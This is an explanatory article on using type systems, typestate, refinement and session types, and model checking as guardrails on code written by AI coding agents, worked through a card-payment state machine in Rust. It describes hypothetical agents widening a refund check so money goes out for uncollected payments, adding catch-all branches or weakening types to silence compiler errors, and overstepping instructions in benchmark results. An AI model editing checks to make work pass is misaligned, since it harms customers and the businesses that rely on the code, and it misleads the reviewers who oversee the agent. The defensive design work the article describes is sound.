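# Type systems and state-machine verification as guardrails on AI-written code

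## State machines in code and the two errors at issue

Type systems and model checkers examine software mechanically. A type system assigns each value in a program a kind, such as number or text, and rejects operations that do not fit that kind. A model checker takes a description of a system and searches the situations the system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. Both are decades old, but a coding agent, meaning a language model that edits a codebase, runs tools and acts on their output, can now produce a change that no person reads line by line. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of such agents, and estimated that between 22.2 and 28.7 percent of the projects had adopted one by February 2026. Teams that cannot read every change need guardrails, which are checks outside the model that reject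 bad changes automatically.

Many of the mistakes worth catching come from doing things in the wrong order. A shop should not ship goods before the customer has ordered them, and a program should not read a file before opening it. A state machine is the usual way to write such rules. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, the actions each state permits, and the state each action leads to. For example, a subway turnstile has two states, Locked and Unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again.

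*Computer Science and State Machines* (Lamport, 2008) defines a state machine as a set S of states, a set I of initial states within S, and a next-state relation N, which is a set of pairs of states. A run of the machine is a sequence s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → … in which s₁ belongs to I and every consecutive pair belongs to N. Where actions matter, Lamport includes the most recent action in the state. The definition covers safety, meaning what must never happen, but not what must eventually happen. It applies to every computer program, since the values of a program's variables and its position in the code make up its state, and each instruction changes that state.

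### Where the state machine hides

Few programs contain anything labelled "state machine". Shopify's *Why developers should be force fed state machines* lists signs by which a web developer can recognise one: a field named "status", yes-or-no fields such as "paid", and timestamps that may be empty, such as "paid_at". The "status" field is the most obvious sign, and the other two are easier to miss. A payment record with three yes-or-no fields for authorized, captured and refunded has eight possible combinations, and the database will store any of them, including a payment that was refunded but never captured.

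A required order of calls is a less visible form of state machine. *What Should Developers Be Aware Of?* (2012), a study of software library documentation, collected rules such as "The getKeyStore method must be invoked before this method may be called" and noted that standard programming languages had no way to express them. *Papaya* (2021) gives the example of a bank-account class whose programmer assumes that other code will set the amount, then apply interest, then read the result. Code that reads the result too early gets a plausible but wrong number.

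Lamport warns that programming languages leave some parts of a program's state unnamed, and that people who reason in those languages tend to overlook those parts. Payment code, for example, may have no variable that records whether money has changed hands, so that this can be inferred only from which function ran last.

### The payment example

For example, a card payment can have five states. It starts as Created, then becomes Authorized when the customer's bank reserves the money, Captured when the shop takes the money, Voided if the shop releases the reservation instead, and Refunded if the shop pays the money back. Four actions cause these changes, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of a state and an action. Four of those pairs are legal.

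| State | authorize | capture | void | refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Created | → Authorized | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Authorized | forbidden | → Captured | → Voided | forbidden |
| Captured | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | → Refunded |
| Voided | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Refunded | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

In Lamport's notation, I contains only Created, and N contains the pairs (Created, Authorized), (Authorized, Captured), (Authorized, Voided) and (Captured, Refunded).

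Commercial payment systems follow rules much like these, with more states. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a merchant cannot directly refund a payment that still awaits capture and must cancel it instead. Once a payment has succeeded, the merchant can no longer cancel it. Primer, a company that connects shops to many payment processors, publishes a table in *Payment lifecycle* showing which of five requests are allowed in each of eight statuses. Of the 40 pairs, 12 are allowed and 28 are blocked, including a refund on an authorized payment.

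### Two errors

Suppose the shop's code contains this function.

```
function refund(payment: Payment) {
  if (payment.status !== "Captured") {
    throw new Error("Cannot refund this payment");
  }
  sendMoney(payment.customer, payment.amount);
  payment.status = "Refunded";
}
```

A coding agent is given a support ticket about a refund button that fails on new orders. It finds the condition that triggers the error message and widens it so that Authorized payments also pass. The button now works, but it sends money to customers whose payments the shop has never collected. The correct fix was to call void. Instead, the agent has added the pair (Authorized, Refunded) to N, which makes this an invalid transition, meaning an action taken in a state where the intended rules forbid it.

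The other error, merged states, occurs when code represents two states with different meanings as one. It looks like tidying. The agent notices that the order page, the confirmation email and the sales report all test whether a payment is "Authorized or Captured", so it replaces the two states with a single one called Paid. The code gets shorter and the three features behave as before. But refund must now accept Paid, because captured payments are Paid, so it also accepts payments that the shop has only authorized. Similarly, void must accept Paid to handle authorized payments, so it also accepts captured ones. Some merges are harmless, but this one is not, because refund and void have to treat the two original states differently.

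Researchers have found similar mistakes when testing agents. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents overstepping their instructions, found unintended changes inside function bodies in up to 59.33 percent of cases. Changes to a function's signature, the name and types that the rest of the program sees, stayed below 5 percent almost everywhere. The widened refund fits that pattern, since its signature is untouched. *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find and repair bugs without a bug report. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 20.0 percent of the tasks. The models did worse on state and lifecycle bugs than on exception handling, and the additional bugs they uncovered seldom depended on state. Stronger models have appeared since, and neither benchmark gives a rate for the two payment errors, but the results suggest that an agent is unlikely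 to notice such an error unaided.

### The agent's loop and the places for a guardrail

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary program around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the task to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to edit a file or run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools.

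In programming work, the cycle is to edit, run checks, read the errors and edit again. Robbes and colleagues describe an agent that edits until the code compiles and then keeps going until the tests pass. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduced 2,000 recorded runs of one agent to a diagram of its behavior, and found a cycle between editing and executing in runs that averaged 87 steps.

The model decides when the work is finished, so a guardrail has to be outside the model. It can go in four places.

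Checks can run as early as the editing session. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that runs a quick check on each Python file after every edit and adds the findings, such as undefined names, to the model's next input. The model may ignore these findings, but a hook can enforce a check. *YUL* (2026) describes a hook as a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop regardless of the model's output, and one that runs before a tool call can block the call. The model then receives the hook's message instead of the result, and the agent can try again.

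The next check is at compile time, when a compiler translates the source code into something a machine can run. A type error at this point stops the compiler from producing a program. The merge check then runs on a server before a change joins the shared codebase. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a practitioner's account, recommends running the same type checker and tests in both the session and the server pipeline, so that the agent gets quick feedback and the pipeline confirms the result on clean machines.

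The last place for a check is run time, while the software is serving customers. Primer's system returns an error code for a forbidden request and leaves the payment unchanged. Logic's *AI Is Forcing Us To Write Good Code* describes putting checks in the company's database, so that an invalid write fails whichever piece of code attempted it. A run-time check runs on the actual payment, but by then the faulty code has already shipped. The check also has to be somewhere the agent's change does not reach, unlike the condition at the top of the refund function, which was a run-time check that the agent edited.

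### What each kind of check establishes

A type checker reads a program without running it and verifies that every operation receives values of the declared types, on every path through the code and for every input. The errors it catches depend on what the types record. If the type of a payment's status allows any of five words, the checker catches a misspelled status but accepts the refund of an authorized payment, because Authorized is one of the five. Giving authorized and captured payments separate types lets the checker reject that refund. This technique is called typestate.

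A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with an expected one. A passing test shows that the program behaved correctly on that run. The payment machine is small enough for 20 tests to cover its table, four for the legal moves and 16 for the moves it should refuse, but somebody has to think of those 16. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that if the developer and the model both forget a case, the tests pass and the bug stays. A test can also exercise the wrong code. In 75.3 percent of the failures in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or checked a helper or stand-in instead.

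A model checker takes a model, which is a simplified description of the system, and an invariant, which is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. For the payment, the model includes a variable called taken, which becomes true at capture and stays true. The invariant is that taken is true for every Refunded payment. The checker starts from Created, follows every permitted action, and either finds no violation or returns a counterexample, the steps that lead to a violation. With the agent's extra move in the model, the counterexample is Created → Authorized → Refunded, with taken still false. The check applies only to the model and does not show that the running code behaves the same way.

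A proof is a logical argument that the program or model meets its specification in all cases, even when there are infinitely many, and a computer can check it step by step. Proofs about state machines commonly use induction, which shows that a claim holds at the start and that no legal move can break it. For example, the claim might be that `taken` is true in Captured and in Refunded. It holds at the start because the machine begins in Created, which is neither of those states. Capture sets `taken` to true. Refund starts from Captured, where `taken` is already true by the claim, and doesn't change it. Authorize and void lead to states the claim doesn't cover. If a refund from Authorized is added, the proof fails at that move, because the claim doesn't establish that `taken` is true in Authorized.

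A checker is sound for a property if everything it accepts really has that property. Soundness rules out false acceptances but not false alarms, and sound checkers commonly reject some programs that would have worked. For example, *Behavioural Types for Memory and Method Safety in a Core Object-Oriented Language* (2020) presents a small formal language where a class declares the order in which other code may call its methods. No program that passes the type checker can read a file before opening it or abandon the file half-used. Everyday languages often weaken such guarantees with an override, which tells the checker to accept something it has not checked. Even without an override, a type checker that guarantees only that a status is one of five words can be sound for that property and still accept code that allows the early refund.

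### What someone has to write down

All four methods compare the code with a specification, a precise statement of what the software must do, written apart from the code. The specification can be a type, an expected result, an invariant, or a theorem. The table of 20 pairs is also a specification. The usefulness of these guardrails depends on what the specification includes, because a mechanical check enforces only distinctions that someone has written down.

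No tool can work out the right table by itself, because the table is partly a business decision. The example forbids void from Captured, but *Charge & Refund Status Values*, from another payment provider, PayFacto, permits a merchant to void a captured charge until the day's batch closes. If an agent adds this move to the shop's code, the same change is a mistake under the first set of rules and a sensible improvement under the second.

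The written rules can be wrong too. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that keeps its research records in a state machine and checks every change against a table of legal transitions. The system rejected all 500 forbidden writes that its developers attempted, but earlier random testing had exposed two faults in the specification itself. In one, the table forbade a claim to move from "stale" to "unsupported", and the check enforced this even though the system's own rules for determining a claim's status required the move.

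The condition is fairly easy to meet for the early refund. The rule that refunds start only from Captured fits in one line, and a check that keeps this line where the agent cannot edit it will reject the change. The condition is harder to meet for the Paid merge, because that change removes the distinction between reserved and taken money. An agent that merges the two states will normally rename them everywhere, including in the types and tests. A checker that takes its list of states from the code then finds four states, used consistently, and reports nothing. It can catch the merge only if it compares the code with a statement, kept outside the change, that reserved money and taken money are different.

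## Typestate: types that permit an operation only in the right state

A programmer can encode a rule such as "refunds start only from Captured" in the program's types, so the compiler checks it on every build. Sum types let the programmer give each state its own form and data. Typestate also gives each state its own operations.

### One variant per state

The payment in the refund function had a status field that could hold any of five words. A record like this usually has other fields that make sense only in some states, such as the bank's code for the reservation and the receipt for the collected money. Both fields must be allowed to be empty, so the program can create a Captured payment with no receipt.

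A sum type, or tagged union, prevents this. Every value of the type takes exactly one of a fixed list of forms, the variants, and a tag inside the value records which one. In the programming language Rust, the payment could look like this:

```rust
enum Payment {
    Created    { amount: u64 },
    Authorized { amount: u64, hold: HoldCode },
    Captured   { amount: u64, receipt: Receipt },
    Voided     { amount: u64 },
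    Refunded   { amount: u64, receipt: Receipt },
}
```

A u64 is a whole number, here the amount in cents. If the function that sends money back requires a receipt, the agent's widened refund does not compile, because an authorized payment has no receipt to pass. This works only if HoldCode and Receipt are different types. If both were plain text, the compiler would accept the hold code in place of the receipt.

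Yaron Minsky, of the trading firm Jane Street, popularized this practice around 2010 with the slogan "make illegal states unrepresentable". His example was a network connection stored as a record with a status and several fields that might be empty, such as the time of the last signal and the time of disconnection. He replaced the record with three variants, Connecting, Connected and Disconnected, each with only the fields that apply to it.

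Alexis King's 2019 essay *Parse, Don't Validate* extended the idea to data that enters a program from outside. A validator checks the data without recording the result in a type, so later code has to check again or assume the data is valid. A parser returns a value whose type records the result. In King's example, a function checks that a list is not empty and returns it as a non-empty list type, so later code can take the first element without another check. In the shop, a function that reads a database row and returns one of the five variants is a parser in this sense.

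Rust's compiler checks that code matching on a sum type handles every variant. Suppose an agent adds a sixth variant, Disputed, for payments that the customer has challenged with the bank. Wherever the code lists the five old variants one by one, the compiler now reports error E0004 and names Disputed as the missing case. These errors show the agent where it needs to decide how to handle Disputed.

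A catch-all branch removes a place from that list. The shop might have this function, written when there were five states:

```rust
fn may_ship(payment: &Payment) -> bool {
    match payment {
        Payment::Created { .. }
        | Payment::Voided { .. }
        | Payment::Refunded { .. } => false,
        _ => true,
    }
}
```

The underscore matches anything the earlier lines did not. Its author meant it to cover Authorized and Captured, but after the agent's change it also covers Disputed, so the shop ships goods for contested payments and the compiler reports nothing. An agent that runs into E0004 can also get rid of the error by adding a new catch-all, which the compiler's help text suggests as one possible fix. Clippy, Rust's standard style checker, has an optional rule that reports catch-all branches on sum types. A team that wants exhaustive matching to work as a guardrail should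 turn that rule on in the merge check.

Exhaustive matching checks that code handles every state, but it doesn't restrict the transitions between states. In the type above, a refunded payment still has its receipt, so a function that refunds both Captured and Refunded payments compiles, and the customer can be refunded twice. The compiler also accepts the Paid merge once the agent has renamed both variants everywhere.

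### What typestate adds

The idea of also checking the transitions between states came out of IBM in the 1980s. Strom's *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* described a language whose compiler guarantees that the operations on each variable come in a permitted order on every path through the code. Strom and Yemini's *Typestate* (1986) defined the concept. A value's type determines all the operations that the program may ever perform on it, and its typestate determines which of those are permitted at a given point.

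Each operation has a required typestate and a resulting one. For example, authorize requires Created and results in Authorized. The compiler goes through the code in order, tracking each variable's typestate. It reports an error when it reaches a refund on a variable whose typestate is Authorized.

Branches complicate the tracking because a variable can be in different typestates at the same line, depending on the path taken, so the original scheme rejects some correct programs. *Extending Typestate Checking Using Conditional Liveness Analysis* (Strom and Yellin, 1993) handles the common case where a variable has a value only if another variable, the tag, equals a certain constant. Its method tracks the link between the two variables and accepts the program, without requiring the programmer to declare the link. A sum type avoids the problem by storing the tag and the data together.

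### The payment in Rust

Rust has no built-in typestate, but a programmer can get the effect with one type per state:

```rust
pub struct Created    { amount: u64 }
pub struct Authorized { amount: u64, hold: HoldCode }
pub struct Captured   { amount: u64, receipt: Receipt }
pub struct Voided     { amount: u64 }
pub struct Refunded   { amount: u64, receipt: Receipt }

impl Created {
    pub fn authorize(self) -> Authorized { /* reserve the money */ }
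}
impl Authorized {
    pub fn capture(self) -> Captured { /* collect the money */ }
    pub fn void(self) -> Voided { /* release the reservation */ }
}
impl Captured {
    pub fn refund(self) -> Refunded { /* pay the money back */ }
}
```

The comments stand in for the function bodies. The four functions match the four legal pairs in the payment table, and the 16 forbidden pairs have no function. The fields are private to the file, so code elsewhere cannot build a Captured payment directly and has to call capture to get one.

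The same pattern works in other languages that can attach functions to specific types. *Efficient compilation and execution of synchronous programs via type-state programming* (2025) shows a traffic light in C++ with one controller type for each color, and points out that a reader can tell from the red controller's code alone that a red light can only stay red or turn green.

Now suppose the agent writes the early refund in the order page:

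```rust
let authorized = created.authorize();
authorized.refund();
```

The compiler reports error E0599 because the type Authorized has no method named refund. The check does not depend on any condition inside refund, so the agent has no condition to widen.

A different mistake is to keep using a payment after it has moved on:

```rust
let captured = authorized.capture();
authorized.void();
```

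This code fails with error E0382, use of a moved value, even though Authorized has a void method. The declaration of capture takes self, so calling it takes the payment away from the caller. After that line, the program can't use the variable authorized and has to continue with captured. The same error stops a program from refunding one captured payment twice.

The agent can still allow the early refund by adding a refund function to Authorized. That edit is harder to make by accident and easier to see, because it adds a public function to the file that defines the payment rules. Agents' unintended changes seldom alter signatures, so a rule is probably safer there, although SWE-MISBEHAVIOR did not test typestate code. A team can also require a person's approval for any change to that file.

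### Aliasing

Two variables are aliases when they refer to the same object. Aliases are common in most languages because assigning an object to a new variable, passing it to a function or storing it in a list copies only the reference. Suppose a and b refer to the same captured payment, and the compiler tracks the state of each variable separately. After a.refund(), the compiler records a as Refunded but still records b as Captured, so it accepts b.refund() and the customer gets the money twice.

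*Illustrating the Mezzo programming language* (2013), about a language in which an object's type changes with its state, gives the condition for avoiding this: no other part of the program may still access the object under its old type. Strom's language met this condition by taking pointers out of the programmer's direct control. Rust meets it with affine values, which a program can use at most once. Writing `let b = a` moves the payment into `b` and makes `a` unusable, so there is never a second variable that still has the type `Captured`. Code that only needs to read the amount can borrow the payment, and the compiler rejects any attempt to capture or refund it during the loan.

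If the agent responds to the moved-value error by making the type Captured copyable, the code can again refund the same payment more than once, because each copy can be passed to refund once. The rule therefore depends on Captured having no copy operation, and a reviewer should treat adding one as a change to the payment table.

Affine values can be used at most once, but they can also go unused, so Rust accepts a function that authorizes a payment and then does nothing more with it. The customer's money stays reserved until the bank releases it. A linear value, which the program must use exactly once, would prevent this.

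*Accumulation Analysis* (2022) found that a checker can soundly enforce 41 percent of published typestate specifications without information about aliases. In these specifications, a call is wrong only because an earlier call is missing, such as sending a request before setting its address. A checker that overlooks an alias may miss the earlier call, but the worst result is a false alarm. The payment rules do need alias information, because a void makes a later capture illegal. A checker that misses a void made through another alias accepts a capture that it should reject.

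### What leaks in TypeScript and Java

TypeScript and Java do not have affine values. A programmer can write the five payment classes in either language, and the compiler will reject authorized.refund() because the class has no such method. But the old variable still works after authorized.capture(), so authorized.void() compiles. The usual remedy is a flag inside the object, which capture sets and every method checks. The mistake then causes a run-time error instead of a compile error, and only if a test or customer takes that path.

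TypeScript has another weakness because it compares most types by their structure. If authorized and captured payments are both plain objects with an identifier and an amount, the compiler treats them as the same type and lets `refund` accept either one. Adding a field with a fixed value, such as `kind: "captured"`, makes the types different. Java avoids this problem because it compares classes by name.

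Java and TypeScript can both check that code handles every variant. Java does this for switches over a sealed interface, a type with a fixed list of subtypes. In TypeScript, the programmer adds a line at the end of the switch that assigns any leftover value to a variable of type `never`. That type has no values, so the line compiles only if the switch handles every variant. A default branch disables the check in Java, as the underscore does in Rust. In either language, a cast can override the declared type.

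In these two languages, typestate prevents the agent's early refund but not a second refund through an old variable. That may be enough to justify separate types for a team with a TypeScript codebase that is worried mainly about the early refund. Preventing the reuse of old payments requires a database check in any case, for reasons explained below.

### Languages that handled aliasing

Researchers have tried several ways to keep typestate without giving up aliases altogether. *Enforcing High-Level Protocols in Low-Level Software* (DeLine and Fähndrich, 2001) presented Vault, a language with C-like syntax. Vault gives each tracked object a key, which exists only during compilation. The compiler tracks which keys the program holds at each line and the state of each key. Several variables can share a key. When the program deletes an object through one of them, the compiler removes the key and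 rejects later access through any variable that depended on it.

DeLine and Fähndrich tested Vault on a floppy-disk driver for Windows 2000, translating 4,900 lines of C into 5,200 lines of Vault. A driver receives requests from the operating system and must complete each one, pass it on or mark it as pending. Some drivers had paths that did none of these. In Vault, a driver function has to return a status value that only those three operations can produce, so a path that skips all three does not compile. The translated driver ran under Windows, though it was not of production quality. The shop could catch forgotten reservations the same way. If the function that finishes an order must return a value that only capture and void can produce, it cannot return normally without calling one of them.

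Vault required a new language, but *The Fugue protocol checker* (DeLine and Fähndrich, 2004) describes a tool that checks annotations added to code in existing languages such as C#. A programmer marks each method with the state it needs and the state it leaves, and marks each parameter or field as NotAliased or MayBeAliased. Fugue allows state changes only on objects that are NotAliased. If code stores such an object somewhere that permits other references, Fugue warns that it can no longer track the object. Its error messages give the object's current state, the state the call requires, and the call the programmer may have forgotten. Fugue checked a standard library of 13,385 methods in under a minute and found several errors in a Microsoft Research website.

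The restriction on aliases spreads because, as Fähndrich and DeLine explain in *Adoption and Focus*, any type that contains a linear value must itself be linear. If an order contains an authorized payment, neither the order nor the customer record that contains the order can have free aliases. The same happens with affine values in Rust, and it is a large part of why adding typestate to an existing program means changing more than the payment code.

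According to *Law and Order for Typestate with Borrowing* (2024), Plaid was the first language to build typestate into its programming model. In Plaid, a programmer defines the read method inside the OpenFile state, so a closed file has no such method. Each reference also has a permission that specifies what other references may do. Plaid's designers found one elaborate form of permission hard to use and seldom needed.

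*Typechecking Protocols with Mungo and StMungo*, by Kouzapas, Dardha and colleagues, presents Mungo, which adds typestate checking to Java without changing its syntax. A programmer attaches a state machine to a Java class, listing which methods are available in each state, and Mungo checks the code that uses the class against it. Most typestate checkers of this kind forbid or limit aliases to tracked objects. *Papaya* argues that this is too restrictive for real software, and instead allows aliases and analyzes the whole program at once. Frama-C, an analysis platform for C, has a current typestate plug-in that adds checks to the code for the platform's other tools to verify.

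Obsidian, a language for programs that hold money on a blockchain, is the closest match to the payment example. *Obsidian* (Coblenz, Oei and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which each object has at most one Owned reference, which can carry the object's state in its type and can change that state. Any number of Unowned references can read the object, but they cannot change its state while an owner might exist. If an object has no owner, several Shared references can all change its state, so the compiler assumes nothing about which state it is in. The programmer can also declare a type to be an asset, and the compiler then reports an error if an asset's owner goes out of scope without passing it on. This prevents a program from losing money by forgetting it. *Can Advanced Type Systems Be Usable?* (Coblenz and Aldrich, 2020) reports a trial with 20 participants in which people using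 Solidity, the ordinary blockchain language, commonly introduced asset bugs that Obsidian detects at compile time.

### What these types cannot express

The Rust version above assumes that every capture succeeds. In practice the bank may decline, or may not answer, and the compiler has no way to predict which. The solution is for capture to return a sum type:

```rust
pub enum CaptureOutcome {
    Done(Captured),
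    Declined(Authorized),
    NoAnswer(CapturePending),
}
```

The calling code has to match on the outcome before it can do anything else with the payment. In the Declined case it gets the authorized payment back and can void it. In Vault, a network socket operation that may fail likewise returns a variant, and the program must examine the result before it can go on to the next operation. The compiler checks that the code handles each case, but it cannot check that the code classified the bank's reply correctly.

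A similar gap opens when the program loads a payment from a database. The row stores the payment's state as text, such as "authorized", and a loading function turns that text into one of the five types. If an agent edits the function so that "authorized" produces a Captured payment, every later type check passes, because the types are still consistent with each other even though the payment's type doesn't match the row. The loading function therefore belongs in the protected file with the transitions, and it should have ordinary tests for each of the five words.

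Tracking state in collections is difficult because a list has a single element type. A list of payments in mixed states has to be a list of the sum type, and the code has to match on each element when taking it out. Vault can keep an unlimited number of tracked objects in a list, but it loses the connection between an object and its particular key when the object goes in. Fugue does not check array elements. To determine the state of the element at position i, it would have to analyze the arithmetic that produced i, and no algorithm can do that in every case.

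Some correct programs fail the check. DeLine and Fähndrich describe a Vault program that releases a block of memory if a condition holds, and later releases it if the condition does not hold. The program releases the memory exactly once on every path, but Vault rejects it because the key is present on one path and absent on the other where the branches of the first test rejoin. The programmer can fix this by recording the difference in a variant. A coding agent that gets this error on correct code might respond by weakening the types.

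For payments, the most serious limit is that types only constrain a single process, which is one running copy of a program. Two of the shop's servers can load the same database row at the same moment. Each gets its own Captured value, calls refund once and obeys the affine rule, but the customer receives two refunds. Obsidian avoids this only because its blockchain runs one transaction at a time. An ordinary shop has to enforce the single refund in its database. For example, before sending any money, each server can run an update that sets the status to Refunded only where it is still Captured. If the update changes no row, another server has already claimed the refund.

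### Refinement and dependent types

Amounts are also hard to track with typestate. Suppose the shop allows partial refunds that total no more than the captured amount. The refunded total on a $100 payment can be anything from 0 to 10,000 cents, so tracking it with one type per state would take 10,001 types.

A refinement type handles this by attaching a logical condition to an ordinary type. The type { n : Int | n > 0 }, for example, contains the positive whole numbers. For partial refunds, every captured payment has to satisfy

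0 ≤ refunded ≤ amount

and the refund function accepts only

part : { n : Int | 0 < n ≤ amount − refunded }

The function then sets the new total to refunded + part, and the checker has to show that the condition still holds. Since part ≤ amount − refunded, the new total is at most amount. Since refunded is at least 0 and part is positive, the new total is also above 0. Checkers pass such formulas to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers and other data are true.

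For each call to `refund`, the checker must prove that the argument satisfies the condition on `part`. If the number comes from a web form, it could be anything, so the proof fails. The programmer has to test the number first, and the solver can then rely on the result inside the branch where the test succeeded. If an agent deletes the test, the code won't compile, even though the test is in a function body and no signature has changed.

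Dependent types are more general because they let a type mention any value in the program. A type can therefore state almost any property, and the programmer supplies a proof where the computer cannot find one. *Beyond-Regular Typestate* (2017) applies this to state machines with a language in which a type can depend on a value as well as a state. The language's references are unique, shared or immutable, because a condition about a field can become false when another alias writes to that field.

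Somebody has to write the conditions, which can take as much thought as writing the code. Solvers also fail to prove some true formulas, especially those that multiply unknown quantities, and the programmer then has to add hints or restructure the code. The proof covers only values in memory, so it does not show that the refunded total loaded from the database is up to date. If the refund limit is a shop's only numerical rule, a database constraint gives most of the benefit with one line of code. Refinement types make more sense when many functions share such limits.

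### Token Budgets: affine types around agents

Software that runs language-model agents can overspend, because every call to a model costs money. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents of overspending from 21 projects. In the most expensive one, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended charges. In 11 of the 110 cases in the paper's wider catalog, one agent had handed work to several others.

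The typical error can occur when three agents share a budget. Each checks that enough money remains, calls the model, and records the cost when the answer arrives. Because the calls take time, all three can check before any has recorded its cost.

Khan wrote a Rust library in which a budget is an affine value with no copy operation. Spending from a budget consumes it and returns a smaller one. Splitting it consumes the parent and returns two children whose amounts add up to the original. Khan then translated the faulty pattern into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three with the same two errors as in the payment example. Giving two agents the same budget, or using the parent after a split, produced the moved-value error E0382. Trying to copy the budget produced the missing-method error E0599.

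Khan also ran the pattern against a live model, with three agents at once and 30 trials for each version. In the first four versions, each call cost $0.00023, and the software had estimated $0.00031 beforehand.

| Version | Budget | Trials over budget | Average spent | Agents allowed to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python, shared budget, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |
| Python, shared budget, with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 23 | 1 of 3 |
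| Rust, affine budget, split three ways | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Rust, affine budget, split three ways | 100 | 0 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |
| Rust, shared budget, with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 of 3 |

A lock lets only one agent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it. The locked Python version stayed within budget as reliably as the affine versions. It also got some work done on a budget of 60, whereas the three-way split gave each agent 20 units and refused them all. (The last version used a shorter prompt, which explains its low cost.) In a separate test with a single agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as the Rust library. The types did not produce a better outcome than careful code, but they made the careless version fail to compile, which matters when the author is a coding agent that may not think of the lock.

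The spending limit is ordinary arithmetic at run time. It depends on the estimate being at least as high as the real cost and on the model provider reporting usage accurately. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. When the provider reported a fifth, all 1,000 did. The types could not detect the underreporting, just as the payment types cannot detect a wrong database row. The estimates also reserved about six times the actual cost on average, so the software can refuse calls that the budget would have covered.

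The technique also has a narrow scope. A budget exists in one process, so several servers sharing a limit need a separate reservation service. None of the 21 projects uses Rust. Khan's Python version relies on a run-time flag that marks a budget as consumed and an experimental plug-in for a Python type checker. The library also rejects some legitimate designs, such as independent agents that share a single budget, unless the programmer adds explicit coordination. Khan connected it to Rig, a Rust agent framework in production use, with about 40 lines of code. Given 40 tasks and a limit of 5 cents, the integration completed 22, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents.

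All of these guarantees depend on restricting access to the function that creates a budget, since code that can create budgets freely can ignore the limit. Khan made that function private and listed the code allowed to use it in a small file under version control. Khan's library also forbids Rust's unsafe mode, which can get around the type rules. That ban does not extend to the outside packages that a program depends on, and a typical Rust agent project has more than a hundred. Khan therefore advises teams to treat the small file as the real boundary. In the shop, the corresponding file contains the five payment types, the four transitions and the function that loads payments from the database.

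## Session types: typed rules for a message exchange

Typestate controls what one program does with a payment it holds in memory. A card payment involves at least two programs, the shop's and the payment service's, and each relies on the other to send the right message at the right time. A session type specifies the order and kind of messages on a communication channel, so a compiler can check each program against it. Kohei Honda introduced the idea in 1993.

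### Both sides of a payment

A binary session type describes a conversation between two parties from the viewpoint of one of them. In the notation of Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021), in *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice*, ! means sending a message and ? means receiving one. The sign ⊕ marks a choice that this party makes, & marks a choice that the other party makes, and end closes the conversation. The shop's side of the payment could look like this:

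```
Shop = !authorize(amount).
       &{ ?approved(hold).
            ⊕{ !capture. ?receipt(code).
                 ⊕{ !refund. ?repaid. end,
                    !finish. end },
               !void. ?released. end },
          ?declined. end }
```

The shop sends the amount and must handle either reply. After an approval, it chooses between capture and void. The refund message appears only after the receipt, so a program that follows this type never requests a refund before capture. After the finish message, the service can stop waiting for a refund.

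The payment service needs the mirror image of this type, its dual. Three rules produce it:

```
dual( ⊕{ !mᵢ. Sᵢ } ) = &{ ?mᵢ. dual(Sᵢ) }
dual( &{ ?mᵢ. Sᵢ } ) = ⊕{ !mᵢ. dual(Sᵢ) }
dual( end )          = end
```

Here each mᵢ is a possible message and Sᵢ is the rest of the conversation after it. A single send or receive counts as a choice with one option. Working inward from the start of the shop's type, !authorize becomes ?authorize, the two replies that the shop must accept become a choice for the service, and the shop's choice between capture and void becomes one that the service must accept. The result is:

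```
Service = ?authorize(amount).
          ⊕{ !approved(hold).
               &{ ?capture. !receipt(code).
                    &{ ?refund. !repaid. end,
                       ?finish. end },
                  ?void. !released. end },
             !declined. end }
```

If one program type-checks against a session type and the other against its dual, each can handle every message the other can send, and neither waits for a message that will never come. The two teams can check their programs without reading each other's code.

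### What the compiler catches

Most languages have no session types, but a library can build them out of ordinary types. Kokke (2019), in *Rusty Variation*, presents one for Rust with three basic types: Send, Recv and End. With it, the shop's steps for an order that it captures and then refunds could look like this:

```rust
type CaptureThenRefund =
    Send<Capture, Recv<Receipt, Send<Refund, Recv<Repaid, End>>>>;

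fn capture_then_refund(s: CaptureThenRefund) -> Option<()> {
    let s = send(Capture, s);
    let (_receipt, s) = recv(s)?;
    let s = send(Refund, s);
    let (_repaid, s) = recv(s)?;
    close(s)
}
```

Each call uses up the channel and returns a new one, whose type lists the remaining steps. The question marks make the function stop early if the other side has gone away.

If a coding agent moves the refund above the capture, the compiler reports a mismatched-types error (E0308), because the channel has type `Send<Capture, …>` at that point and the refund call requires `Send<Refund, …>`. Deleting the line that receives the receipt causes the same error, because the channel still has a `Recv` type when the refund call requires a `Send`. Sending the capture twice on the same channel causes a moved-value error (E0382), because channels are affine values, like the payments in the typestate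 version.

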